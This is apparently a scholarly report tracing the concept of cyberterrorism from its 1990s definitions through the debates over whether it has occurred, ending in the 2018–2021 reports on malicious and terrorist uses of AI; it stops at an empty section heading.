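# Cyberterrorism and Terrorist Use of AI: The Concept from the 1980s to 2026

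## How cyberterrorism was named and defined, 1980s to 2001

Cyberterrorism, a term from security studies, has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means a politically motivated attack on computer systems that causes violence, or harm severe enough to spread fear. In the broad sense, it means any terrorist activity that relies on computers or the internet, including propaganda, fundraising and planning. Brickey (2012) reports in *Defining Cyberterrorism* that most specialists prefer the narrow sense, and this report uses that sense when the word appears without a qualifier.

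Many cases count as cyberterrorism under a broad definition, but scholars still dispute whether any does under a narrow one. In 2012 a French court convicted Adlene Hicheur, an operative of al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, who had uploaded jihadist material, distributed encryption software, moderated a website and set up online payments for the group. Brickey proposes a definition broad enough to include such work. Under the narrow definition, it is ordinary support for terrorism carried out over a network, because nobody attacked a computer system.

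Hicheur's conduct was *terrorist use of the internet*, which means using networks to recruit, communicate, raise money or plan rather than to attack. *Hacktivism* is politically motivated hacking meant to protest or disrupt without causing grave harm. Hacktivists often use *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a website or service with requests so that legitimate users cannot reach it. *Critical infrastructure* means systems such as power, water, transport and emergency services whose failure would endanger a population. The Georgetown University computer scientist Dorothy Denning (1999) records that a commission President Clinton formed in 1996 identified eight such infrastructures in the United States, including banking and finance.

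### Collin's coinage and Pollitt's reply

Barry Collin, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Intelligence in California, explained the idea of cyberterrorism in a talk at a criminal-justice symposium in Chicago, which Brickey dates to 1996. In *The Future of CyberTerrorism*, Collin distinguished the physical world of matter and energy, where people live, from the virtual world of symbols, where programs run and data moves. He argued that cyberterrorism strikes where the two converge, at points where changing data changes what people eat or whether their aircraft collide. Every newly computerised task adds another such point, so on his account the danger grows even if terrorists' motives stay the same.

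Collin named three kinds of act: destruction, alteration, and acquisition and retransmission (which he treated as one). In his view, a terrorist also needs scale and publicity, which ruled out the people he called crackers, who break into systems for amusement or to annoy. Someone who opens and shuts a stranger's garage door, or changes a website to say that a government is evil, is an amateur rather than a cyberterrorist.

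His examples, which Stanford University's *Cyber-Terrorism* page reproduces, are much grimmer. In one, a cyberterrorist kills a nation's children by changing the iron supplement at a cereal factory. In others, cyberterrorists make two airliners collide, alter the formulas of medicines, burn a suburb by changing the pressure in its gas lines, or stop the banks and stock exchanges until people lose confidence in the economy. In another, computers link bombs placed all over a city.

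Collin's scenarios do not all illustrate the same idea. In the bomb scenario, a computer triggers the explosives, but nobody attacks a computer system. Nobody dies in the banking scenario. None of the scenarios depends on stolen data, so none illustrates acquisition and retransmission. Collin also weakened his exclusion of amateurs later in the talk, when he said that privacy and military secrecy could turn mere snooping into "acts of terror". He told his audience that all the scenarios were already possible and that some had happened in various nations, but he did not say which ones or where.

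The claim that "cyberterrorism" was coined in the 1980s rests on one sentence by Collin. He said in the talk that he had coined the term "a decade ago", which would put it in the mid-1980s. Denning and Brickey both repeated this date. Brickey cited the talk, while Denning cited only its printed version, Collin (1997), *Future of Cyberterrorism*. Collin may well have said the word in the 1980s, but the printed record starts later, though still before his talk. Merriam-Webster's *Cyberterrorism* entry dates the first known use to 1994. Littleton (1995), *Information Age Terrorism*, a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, already distinguished cyberterrorism, with weapons such as malicious software, from "technoterrorism", in which terrorists use ordinary explosives on infrastructure to cause disruption in cyberspace.

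Mark Pollitt, an FBI special agent, discussed Collin's scenarios in a 1997 conference paper. His working definition, which Denning quotes, describes cyberterrorism as a premeditated, politically motivated attack on information, computer systems, programs or data that results in violence against noncombatants and is carried out by subnational groups or clandestine agents. This largely matches the US State Department's definition of terrorism, with computers added. *Cyberterror* (Nelson, Choi and colleagues, 1999), a study by five military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets out the State Department's definition in full. Pollitt left out its remark that terrorists usually intend to influence an audience. He kept violence as a strict requirement, so an attack that ruined a stock exchange without causing violence would not qualify.

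Pollitt then went through the scenarios and asked who would notice each attack. To make cereal toxic, the attacker would need so much iron that the assembly line would run out of it, and the cereal would taste wrong. In the air traffic case, controllers would see the problem, and pilots are trained to catch controllers' errors and to fly without air traffic control. In a passage quoted by Stanford University (2010), Pollitt wrote that "at present" too few physical processes were controlled by computers alone for terrorists to do much damage of the classic kind this way.

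This argument works well for the cereal example but less well for the medicines, where a wrong dose may look and taste like the right one and catching it depends on quality control. Pollitt also saw that his argument would hold only while people stood between the computer and the harm. He concluded that societies adding more technology must keep enough human oversight to protect those who depend on it.

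### Denning's four conditions

On 23 May 2000 Denning testified before a House of Representatives panel on terrorism. The study *Cyberterrorism* describes the result as perhaps the most widely known definition of the term. Denning (2000), in *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, set out conditions that come apart as follows:

1. Someone makes an unlawful attack, or threatens one, against computers, networks or the information stored in them.
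2. The purpose is to intimidate or coerce a government or its people.
3. The attacker is pursuing a political or social objective.
4. The attack results in violence against persons or property, or at least causes enough harm to generate fear.

Denning listed death or injury, explosions, plane crashes, water contamination and severe economic loss as examples of harm serious enough for cyberterrorism. Attacks on critical infrastructure could qualify if their effects were serious enough. She excluded attacks that disrupt nonessential services or mainly annoy their victims and cost them money.

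The definition gives no figure for "severe economic loss." Denning told the same panel that the recent ILOVEYOU virus had cost an estimated several billion dollars, and that denial-of-service attacks on Yahoo, eBay and other sites that February had cost more than a billion. She presented neither as cyberterrorism, presumably because neither had a known political aim. If whoever wrote the virus had included a list of demands to the US government, the incident would seem to meet all four conditions, even with no physical damage.

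Threats are also hard to classify. The first condition includes them, but the fourth concerns an attack's results, and a threat alone can result only in fear. Denning's written evidence, *Statement of Dorothy E. Denning*, describes a 1996 case in which a hacker allegedly linked to the white supremacist movement temporarily disabled a Massachusetts internet provider, damaged some of its records, and promised "true electronic terrorism". Whether the promise counts as cyberterrorism depends on how much it frightened people.

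Fear is the vaguest of these terms. Denning did not say whose fear counts or how much of it there must be, and she admitted that classifying her own incidents was "a judgement call". In one incident, Tamil guerrillas calling themselves the Internet Black Tigers sent Sri Lankan embassies 800 e-mails a day for two weeks. Intelligence authorities described this as the first known terrorist attack on a country's computer systems. The attackers belonged to an armed movement, had a political aim and targeted a government, but they did no serious harm. In another, Spanish protesters swamped an internet provider with bogus messages until it removed a Basque separatist website. This was successful coercion, but the target was a private organisation and nobody was hurt. Denning also expected journalists to cover practically any computer attack, and enough alarming coverage could make a minor one frightening.

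The conditions about purpose are hard to apply without knowing who the attacker is. Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of protecting key information systems, said in June 2000 that telling hackers from terrorists would be a "tough call". According to Nextgov/FCW's *Are cyberterrorists for real?*, he wondered whether officials should drop the word "cyberterrorism" in favour of "information warfare".

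Five months before her testimony, Denning had defined cyberterrorism differently. Her December 1999 paper, on how people used the internet to influence foreign policy, put activism, hacktivism and cyberterrorism on a scale of increasing damage, and used cyberterrorism to mean politically motivated hacking "intended to cause grave harm". The definition in her testimony depends instead on the harm an attack actually causes. If someone interfered with air traffic control in order to kill, and the controllers caught it in time, as Pollitt predicted they would, the attack would be cyberterrorism under the 1999 wording but probably not under the 2000 wording, unless news of the attempt caused enough fear by itself. Denning conceded in the earlier paper that the boundaries were fuzzy, and that some people would call an e-mail flood hacktivism while others would call it cyberterrorism.

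The officers at the Naval Postgraduate School used a broader definition, under which cyberterrorism was the unlawful destruction or disruption of "digital property" to frighten or pressure a government or society for political, religious or ideological ends. The State Department had counted 111 international terrorist attacks on US targets in 1998, and 77 of them were bombings of an oil pipeline in Colombia that put nobody in fear of their life. The officers reasoned that if destroying a pipeline can be terrorism, destroying data can be too. The analogy is reasonable for destruction but much weaker for disruption, because a mail server blocked by a flood of traffic works again once the flood stops, while a bombed pipeline has to be repaired.

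British law went further in the same direction. The *Terrorism Act 2000*, in force from February 2001, covers the use or threat of action "designed seriously to interfere with or seriously to disrupt an electronic system", if the aim is both to influence the government or intimidate the public and to advance a political, religious or ideological cause. The Act lists such disruption as an alternative to violence, so an attack can qualify without injuring or frightening anybody. A failed attack can also qualify, because the action only has to be "designed" to disrupt.

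### Who could do it, and who would want to

Denning proposed a two-part test for judging how likely cyberterrorism is: whether there are vulnerable targets whose failure could lead to violence or severe harm, and whether there are actors with the capability and motivation to attack them. Threat assessments commonly call the second part *capability and intent*.

Her main evidence about targets was Eligible Receiver, a US military exercise of 1997. Government teams using tools freely available on the internet gained privileged access to numerous military systems, and the exercise found weaknesses in the power grid and the 911 emergency service. Denning's 1999 paper adds that the teams attacked no civilian system and that the part about the grid and 911 consisted of written scenarios, so the findings about civilian systems were an informed guess rather than direct evidence like that for military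 networks.

Denning found that many hackers had the skills but no wish to cause violence, while terrorists who wished to cause it seemed to lack the ability, or the interest, to do so through computers. She worried most about cases between the two, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had written programs for 10 government agencies and no fewer than 80 companies in Japan, which gave it a chance to plant hidden code, though Denning cited no evidence that it had done so. She judged the threat "mainly theoretical" and told the panel that for the time being "the truck bomb poses a much greater threat than the logic bomb". A logic bomb is hidden code that does its damage when some condition is met.

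She relied heavily on the Naval Postgraduate School study for the part of the test that concerned actors. Nelson and colleagues complained that earlier reports had listed weaknesses and assumed that terrorists would exploit them. "Vulnerability is not synonymous with threat", they wrote. So they tried to work out what different kinds of group would want and how long it would take them to get it.

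| Level of capability | What the group can do | Time needed from scratch | Groups likely to seek it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-unstructured | Basic hacks on individual systems with other people's tools | – | Far-right extremists |
| Advanced-structured | More sophisticated attacks on several systems or networks; can modify or write basic tools | 2 to 4 years | Revolutionary groups, ethno-nationalist separatists, "New Age" or single-issue groups |
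| Complex-coordinated | Coordinated attacks that cause mass disruption despite varied defences | 6 to 10 years | Religious groups |

The officers inferred each group's interest in cyberterrorism from what they thought it wanted. Religious groups had a record of indiscriminate violence, which suited mass disruption. Revolutionaries would want to control the side effects, and separatists would want something to add to their bombings. Far-right groups would get neither intimacy nor catharsis from attacking a computer, and they relied on networks themselves. The most immediate danger came from single-issue groups such as the Animal Liberation Front, which lived among suitable targets and might accept disruption in place of destruction. Hackers were poor candidates because they had more reason to keep the internet running than to bring it down.

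The time estimates are less certain than they look in a table. The officers based them on the skills an attack would need: technical knowledge and the ability to analyse a target and to plan and coordinate the operation. Through study alone, a group might reach the advanced-structured level in one year and the complex-coordinated level about a year after that. The longer estimates allow for gaining experience. A group could also save time by hiring help or finding a sponsor. The estimates also left out insiders, whom Denning counted among the main reasons nobody can fully secure a system. An employee who already knows the plant and has a password can skip much of the training.

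The officers expected terrorists in the near future to use computers mostly to aid other attacks. They called this "cyberterror support", meaning the unlawful use of information systems to help an attack without coercing anyone directly. In one case from Denning's testimony, the Provisional Irish Republican Army hired hackers to obtain the home addresses of police and intelligence officers, then used the addresses to plan to kill those officers in a single night. Even this category excluded lawful uses such as e-mail and propaganda, and the officers who defined it regarded gathering public information from the web as library research.

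## Whether cyberterrorism has ever happened: the debate since 2001

In 2012 a team at Swansea University asked researchers whether a cyberterrorist attack had ever happened. Of the 113 who answered, 55 said yes, 55 said no and three did not know, as Macdonald, Jarvis and colleagues (2013) report in *Cyberterrorism: A Survey of Researchers*.

Macdonald, Jarvis and Nouri sent their questionnaire to more than 600 people between June and November 2012 and received 118 replies from 24 countries. In *The Cyberterrorism Threat* (2014), they explain that they searched for people who had published on cyberterrorism since 2004, then added recent authors and editorial board members from four terrorism journals. They also asked respondents to suggest others and wrote to two British academic mailing lists. They accept that such a sample cannot represent the field statistically. About six in ten respondents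 worked in the United States or Britain, and half came from political science or international relations. Respondents from those two disciplines were unusually doubtful that cyberterrorism had ever happened, making up 69 per cent of those who said it had not and only 34 per cent of those who said it had. Nobody from law or criminology said it had not.

Respondents' views on whether an attack had happened did not determine whether they saw a threat. Of the 110 who answered a question about the threat, 63 called it significant, which the published report rounds up to 58 per cent. A third of those 63 did not think an attack had happened yet. Even among respondents who said there had been no attack, more saw a significant threat (35 per cent) than denied one (29 per cent).

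Most of the disagreement was about the definition. Respondents who said cyberterrorism had never happened rarely disputed that the well-known incidents had occurred. Eight said that states had carried them out, and seven said that the incidents had caused no violence. One wrote that weaponised computer code had never killed or injured anybody, although Denning (2011), in *Whither Cyber Terror?*, had already described an attack that derailed four Polish trams in 2008 and injured a dozen passengers. However, 69 per cent of those asked said without qualification that states can commit cyberterrorism, and another 14 per cent agreed with reservations. Under that view, many more incidents could count as cyberterrorism.

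The team repeated the survey in 2017 and received 120 complete and four partial responses from 30 countries. The comparison below uses the first report and Macdonald, Lavis and colleagues (2018), *Cyberterrorism: A Survey of Researchers Five Years On*.

| Share of those answering who said that... | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| an attack has taken place | 49% | 65% |
| no attack has taken place | 49% | 34% |
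| cyberterrorism is a significant threat | 58% | 67% |
| a political or ideological motive is an important element | 87% | 100% |
| violence against people or property is an important element | 47% | 50% |
| non-state perpetrators are an important element | 35% | 33% |

In *Cyberterrorism Today?* (2022), Macdonald, Jarvis and Lavis describe growing agreement about the core of the concept and a growing sense that attacks have happened. The survey answers suggest that this sense stems more from the actions of governments than from those of terrorists. The incidents that respondents named most often in 2017 were Stuxnet (eight people), attacks on Ukraine (five), the WannaCry ransomware (five) and the attacks on Estonia (four). Investigators usually trace all of these to states or to hackers sympathetic to one. Seventy-three per cent of respondents rated states a high cyberterrorism threat, while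 48 per cent said the same of terrorist organisations. The share of political scientists among respondents was only about four percentage points lower in 2017, so a change in who replied explains little of the growing sense that attacks have happened.

The second survey also tested the definition with scenarios, two of them taken from Collin's talk. About 81 per cent of respondents said that a terrorist group would commit cyberterrorism by making airliners collide through air traffic control, or by poisoning children through the controls of a cereal factory. Nearly as many, 77 per cent, applied the term to hacking a stock exchange and wrecking the economy without killing anyone. Only 29 per cent applied it to bombing the exchange's computer room with the same economic result. For most researchers, then, the digital means matter more than the violence. Only eight of the 124 respondents took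 the broadest view, that hijackers commit cyberterrorism when they buy their tickets online.

### Six cases and Denning's conditions

Denning's four conditions of 2000 do not mention who the attacker is, but her 2006 definition covers only "highly damaging" attacks by non-state actors. The later definition also drops physical harm as the typical result, describing the cyberterrorist as destroying or disrupting digital property rather than committing physical violence. Maura Conway of Dublin City University quotes it in *Against Cyberterrorism* (2011), a column in *Communications of the ACM*.

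None of the following cases meets all four of the 2000 conditions beyond dispute.

| Case | Attack on computers | Intended to intimidate or coerce | Political or social objective | Violence, or enough harm to cause fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland sewage, 2000 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Estonia, 2007 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
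| Islamic State's list, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fear, but of physical attack |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Disputed |
| Aliquippa water authority, 2023 | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No |

The Queensland case is the easiest to classify. Vitek Boden had worked for the firm that installed a sewage works' control system. After the local council turned him down for a job, he used his knowledge of the system to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into rivers, parks and the grounds of a hotel. Kenney (2015), in *Cyber-Terrorism in a Post-Stuxnet World*, classes this as personal revenge. Boden damaged critical infrastructure, but he wanted nothing from the public or the government except revenge.

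Estonia was the example respondents cited most in 2012. After the government removed a Soviet war memorial from central Tallinn, hackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and temporarily cut off access to online banking and government pages. The defence minister said the attacks had "caused intimidation", which is the best evidence for the fear condition. Kenney found no sign that Estonians expected physical harm, and cites the US National Research Council's judgement that the attacks mainly caused inconvenience. Street riots over the same memorial killed one person and injured dozens. Denning classified the computer attacks as protest.

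The malicious program Stuxnet caused physical damage, which the attacks on Estonia had not. According to Kenney, the United States and Israel used it to change the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, ruining many of them while the plant's engineers saw recordings of normal operation. Both governments deny involvement. Iran's government called the attack cyberterrorism.

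Kenney disagrees, because the attackers made no public threats and did not try to terrify a wider audience. But he also says that they meant to signal to the Iranian authorities that enriching weapons-grade uranium "would not be tolerated". That sounds much like coercing a government, which is all that Denning's 2000 definition requires. Kenney can exclude Stuxnet because his stricter test requires that the attack spread fear beyond its immediate victims and that the attacker not be a state. A critic could reply that attackers who hide their sabotage for months are trying to break machines, not send a message. But if Kenney is right about the signal, Stuxnet meets the 2000 definition, and only Denning's later restriction to non-state actors excludes it.

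Whether the Ukrainian case counts as cyberterrorism depends on the same restriction. In December 2015 intruders remotely cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The political setting was clear because the two countries were in conflict, but the attackers made no demand. Denning said that attacks on critical infrastructure could qualify "depending on their impact". A winter blackout of a few hours is more serious than a nuisance but much less serious than a plane crash, and her definition gives no way to tell which it is closer to.

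Islamic State's list of US personnel is the strongest candidate for cyberterrorism involving a terrorist group. In June 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovan hacker living in Malaysia, broke into a US company's server and stole the personal details of about 1,300 military and government personnel. He gave them to Junaid Hussain, a British member of Islamic State, and the two discussed publishing a hit list. That August, Hussain posted the details on Twitter with a warning that the group's soldiers would "strike at your necks in your own lands". The Associated Press (2016), in *Hacker who aided Islamic State reveals complexity and challenges of terrorism*, reported that the list "sent chills" through the people on it.

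The attack, the aim and the wish to intimidate are all clear in this case. But the people named feared that someone would come to their door and kill them, and the intrusion's effect on a computer would not have frightened them by itself. The case resembles the Provisional IRA's use of hackers to find officers' addresses, except that Islamic State published its list, which turned the stolen data into a threat. It could count as cyberterrorism under a broad reading of "harm to generate fear".

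When Ferizi pleaded guilty, US Attorney Dana Boente used the term "cyber terrorism", according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) in *ISIL-Linked Hacker Pleads Guilty to Providing Material Support*. But he was charged with providing material support to a terrorist organisation and accessing a protected computer without authorisation, so the court did not have to define cyberterrorism. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in September 2016. According to a later Justice Department filing, a court reduced this to time served in December 2020, partly because of his health and a Covid outbreak.

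The attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, shows how hard it can be to separate state attacks from terrorism. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers took over an Israeli-made controller at a pumping station and displayed a message declaring all equipment made in Israel a target. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing, much as Pollitt would have predicted, so the attack does not meet the harm condition. US agencies tied the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Because the Corps is part of the Iranian state, a definition restricted to non-state actors would exclude the group even if it had poisoned the town, although the United States has listed the Corps as a foreign terrorist organisation since 2019.

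### Why terrorists have kept to bombs

Armed groups use the internet every day but have not carried out lethal attacks through it, and sceptics usually point first to a lack of skill. Conway's 2011 column cites a study of 404 members of violent Islamist groups. Of the 178 whose field of post-school study was known, only eight had trained in computing. She adds that educated people fail at much simpler attacks, citing the doctors who tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007. Denning gives similar evidence from jihadist forums, where one writer proposed attacking the enemy's "data flow charts" and admitted that he knew nothing about flow charts.

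The education figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a group may need only a few specialists and could hire them. Conway doubts that hiring would work, because outsiders might be informers and terrorists could not judge their competence. In *Cyberterrorism: Hype and Reality* she describes a simulation that brought a hacker together with members of armed groups, including the Basque group ETA and the Tamil Tigers. They disagreed about tactics and communicated so badly that the exercise broke down. One simulation proves little, and the same chapter describes West German hackers who sold stolen information to the Soviet KGB in the 1980s, though selling information is very different from agreeing to kill people.

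Denning pointed out in 2000 that attackers may also find it harder to achieve a chosen level of damage with a cyberattack than with a physical weapon, because computer systems are complex. Conway notes that terrorists tend to trust tools they have built and tried themselves, and the political scientist Giampiero Giacomello concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that conventional weapons remain better at killing. Al-Qaeda's English-language magazine *Inspire* published instructions for making a bomb in a home kitchen, but Denning observed that, as of 2011, it had not published instructions for even a rudimentary computer attack.

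Conway's own argument is about publicity. Terrorists want an audience, but a power cut or a contaminated reservoir gives television little to show, and people may think it was an accident. She contrasts the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the second aircraft removed any doubt that the first crash was deliberate, with the blackout in the north-eastern United States in August 2003. If terrorists had caused that blackout, she wrote, it would have been "a spectacular failure", because nobody knew they were responsible. This is a good argument against secret attacks, but it is less convincing where a group can prove it was responsible, for example by announcing the next blackout in advance.

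Those who are more concerned about cyberterrorism draw on some of the same facts. Gabriel Weimann, a scholar of terrorism and the media, lists the attractions of computer attacks as anonymity, low cost, distance, a wide choice of targets and the potential for mass casualties. Anonymity helps an attacker escape, although a group that stays anonymous gives up publicity. Those who are concerned also stress that societies keep connecting more of the systems they depend on to computer networks. By 2011 researchers had shown that attackers could interfere with pacemakers, insulin pumps and car brakes. Denning reported these findings but still called cyberterrorism hypothetical, because a weakness in a device does not mean that anyone is willing and able to exploit it.

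They also argue that the absence of cases so far proves little. Chad Parks wrote in 2003 that, as of 10 September 2001, no organised group had ever hijacked four airliners and crashed them into buildings. He is right that absence does not show impossibility. But the same argument applies to any disaster that has never occurred, and each further year without a case should count at least a little against the more urgent predictions. The political scientist Michael Stohl inferred from the lack of cases that terrorists must be short of either motivation or ability.

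### Conway's change of mind

Conway surveyed the literature from 1996 to 2009 in *What is Cyberterrorism and How Real is the Threat?* and concluded that no narrowly defined act had yet occurred or was likely in the near future. She said the same in 2011. In *Reality Check* (2014), she argued that the debate had focused too much on what technology made possible and too little on terrorism. But in a later chapter, *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat? – Yes*, which cites an August 2017 interview, she called cyberterrorism "a real and growing threat".

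One of Conway's two reasons for answering yes depends on the definition. If cyberterrorism includes any use of the internet by terrorists, as the computer security researchers Sarah Gordon and Richard Ford proposed, then Islamic State's propaganda already qualifies. Conway doesn't rely on this reason alone, because she says most scholars would reject so broad a definition. She still finds no past case that meets Denning's definition, but her forecast has changed.

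The new forecast rests on recruitment and targets. Hussain and his successor Siful Haque Sujan showed that a terrorist group could attract fairly skilled hackers, though drone strikes killed both men in 2015. Islamic State had also inspired people it had never met to drive vehicles into crowds, and Conway suggests that a group could call for computer attacks in the same way. This would avoid the risks of hiring that she had stressed earlier. Billions of poorly secured devices, many of them medical, were also going online, which gave attackers more targets.

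The comparison with vehicle attacks is the weak point, because almost anyone can drive a van. A call for volunteers brings in willing people, but the sceptics' objection was about skill. Conway is also uncertain about timing. She writes that it "can only be a short time" before some group meets the narrowest definition, but concludes that Islamic State is not yet capable of a major attack, though one "cannot be ruled out in the longer term". Her title suggests that she was writing one side of a set debate, which may explain some of the more confident sentences.

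### How people use the label

Constructivists study how officials, journalists and scholars come to describe events as cyberterrorism, and what results, rather than whether the events fit the definition. One respondent to the 2012 survey declined to pick out important elements of cyberterrorism because, the respondent wrote, an action becomes cyberterrorism only after someone has labelled it so.

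Conway's earlier work provides useful examples for this approach. She found American newspapers applying the word "cyberterrorism" to a man who threatened schoolchildren online, and to hackers who disabled a county court's webcam at the cost of a $400 hard drive. Ralf Bendrath traced how American fears shifted between cyberterrorism and cyberwar with little regard to actual events. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* places scenarios of digital catastrophe in a longer history of Western fears about technology running out of control.

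The fullest evidence comes from a study of more than 500 news items published by 31 outlets between 2008 and 2013, which Whiting, Macdonald and Jarvis summarise in *Cyberterrorism: Understandings, Debates and Representations*. Two-thirds of the items expressed marked concern and 2 per cent were openly sceptical, but a fifth of the researchers surveyed in 2012 denied that there was a significant threat. Together, the outlets published about five items a month mentioning cyberterrorism before October 2010, 35 in that month, and more than ten a month afterwards.

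The paper links the jump to a British security strategy and to news about Stuxnet. The strategy's role partly supports the constructivists, since a government document can raise alarm without any attack. But Stuxnet destroyed machines, so journalists were responding to a real event, even if most scholars would call it sabotage by states.

The label can also have legal consequences. In 2017, a butcher in India faced a police complaint under the country's cyberterrorism provision for posting a 12-second video of a cow being slaughtered. A constructivist would ask who chose that provision and what they hoped to gain. The case does not meet the first condition of Denning's definition, because the butcher had not attacked a computer.

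## How lists of malicious AI uses took up the concept, 2018 to 2021

While terrorism scholars were still arguing about whether cyberterrorism had ever happened, researchers in AI and security began listing the harm that people might do with AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered attackers of every kind. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), applied much of the same scheme to terrorists. Many of the attacks in both reports resemble those in Collin's talk, but the reports sorted them mainly by technique, whereas Denning had asked what an attacker wanted and how much harm resulted.

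### From properties of AI to kinds of threat

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, among them OpenAI. The report defines malicious use "loosely", as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Fraudsters, secret police and terrorist groups can all meet that definition, because it does not specify the attacker or the attack's ultimate purpose. It does require intent, so the report excludes accidents and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. The report covers only AI that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. The word "cyberterrorism" does not appear in the main text.

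Brundage and colleagues started with properties of the technology, whereas Nelson and colleagues had started in 1999 with groups and their aims. They called an AI system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if adding computing power or copies lets it do the task many more times. AI also spreads quickly, because researchers publish their methods and often their code, so others can reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. It can give attackers anonymity and psychological distance, since someone who sends an autonomous weapon to kill need not be there or look at the victim. Some systems outperform every human at their task, but they also have weaknesses that people lack, such as misreading an image after someone changes a few of its pixels.

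From these properties the authors predicted three changes, unless defences improved:

1. Existing threats would expand, as more people became able to carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets.
2. New threats would appear, because AI can do things that people cannot, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and because attackers can exploit the weaknesses of AI systems that other people rely on.
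3. The typical attack would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace, and would more often exploit weaknesses in AI.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence gave spear phishing, which means tricking a particular person with a tailored message, as its main example of the first change. Spear phishing works better than sending everyone the same message but takes much more labour, and the report predicted that AI would weaken that trade-off. Both reports cite an experiment on Twitter. According to UNICRI and UNCCT, a program sent tailored messages to 819 users and succeeded with 275, while a person sent them to 129 and succeeded with 49. The person had a slightly better success rate, 38 per cent against 34, but the program worked about six times as fast. That speed is a large gain for a fraudster, who profits from volume, but a smaller one for a terrorist group that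 wants a single frightening attack.

Anonymity also has drawbacks for terrorists because, as Conway stressed, they want publicity. But a group can claim an attack while hiding the individuals who carried it out, so the argument about anonymity still has some force. The argument about psychological distance probably matters less for groups that can already find suicide bombers.

Brundage and colleagues divided threats into digital, physical and political security. Only one of their scenario headings names terrorists. It comes under physical security and covers "terrorist repurposing of commercial AI systems", such as using drones or autonomous vehicles to deliver explosives and cause crashes. The digital security chapter discusses criminals and states but not terrorists. The political security chapter mentions terrorism in passing, as a cause that someone might recruit for with precisely targeted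 messages.

Cyberterrorism in the narrow sense belongs partly to the digital domain and partly to the physical one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* accepted such overlaps and noted that hackers could hurt people by using AI against machinery. It also observed that a successful hacker can control far more of a modern car than of one built 20 years earlier, which is close to Collin's argument about computerisation. Like Pollitt, it raised concerns about human oversight, and warned that attackers who subverted an AI system might do more damage than they could if a human were still in control.

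*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) identified no publicly documented case in which an attacker had used AI against computer systems, although it warned that investigators might struggle to tell AI from simple automation or human labour. It cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62 per cent of respondents expected such attacks within 12 months.

### The UN list of sixteen uses

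UNICRI and UNCCT started from *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 catalogue of criminal uses that UNICRI had written with Europol and the security company Trend Micro. They relied mainly on articles, official reports and news stories, and held one online meeting of experts, on 9 February 2021, to supplement their conclusions and collect ideas for recommendations. Saudi Arabia funded the project.

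They drew on evidence about crime because they had so little about terrorism. They found "no clear evidence of the actual use of AI by terrorist organizations", meaning direct use, specifically to improve or amplify an attack. This definition excluded incidental uses, such as spelling correction on a terrorist's phone.

UNICRI and UNCCT also had thin evidence that terrorists were interested in AI. A 2016 video seemed to show Islamic State testing a driverless car, but somebody was steering it by remote control. In March 2020 a supporter of the group shared a video about how facial recognition could help the authorities foil plots and catch the people behind them, which is better evidence that he feared AI than that he planned to use it. The strongest evidence concerned drones, which Islamic State had used to kill two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in 2016. UNICRI and UNCCT counted drones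 as "AI-related" because some can fly partly by themselves, but they acknowledged that terrorists' drones still depended heavily on human control.

UNICRI and UNCCT borrowed the three domains of the 2018 report but dropped the political one. People generally understand terrorism as politically motivated, so the label would do little to separate one terrorist act from another. They kept the cyber and physical domains and added headings for financing, propaganda and other tactics. The table shows the resulting list. Its last column applies Denning's first condition, which UNICRI and UNCCT did not use.

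| Heading | Uses listed | Does it involve attacking a computer system? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Denial-of-service attacks; malware; ransomware; password guessing; defeating the CAPTCHA tests that tell people from programs; encryption and decryption | Mostly, but encryption only hides messages |
| Physical attacks | Autonomous vehicles; drones with facial recognition; genetically targeted bioweapons | No |
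| Financing | Imitating a voice to commit fraud; cryptocurrency trading | Mostly not |
| Propaganda and disinformation | Deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and other manipulated content | No |
| Other tactics | Surveillance; fake online identities; passport photos that match more than one person; manipulating people online | Sometimes, as a step towards breaking in |

Six of the sixteen uses come under the cyber heading, which itself covers more than cyberterrorism. To illustrate encryption, UNICRI and UNCCT cited a French national sentenced to five years in prison in 2012, in a case involving encrypted e-mails between members of terrorist organisations. The man was evidently Adlene Hicheur, whose case counts as cyberterrorism only in the broad sense of the word.

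They used the word itself in both senses. One passage describes DeepLocker, a program that IBM researchers built to show how malware could lie dormant until it recognised its intended victim's face or voice. They wrote that such tools would worsen the threat of "cyber-terrorism", which suggests the narrow sense. Later they repeated a remark by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, that using social media and the dark web to coordinate attacks, spread propaganda and recruit was the new frontier of cyberterrorism. His remark makes sense only if the term covers nearly everything terrorists do online.

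### Two examples, sorted by technique and by harm

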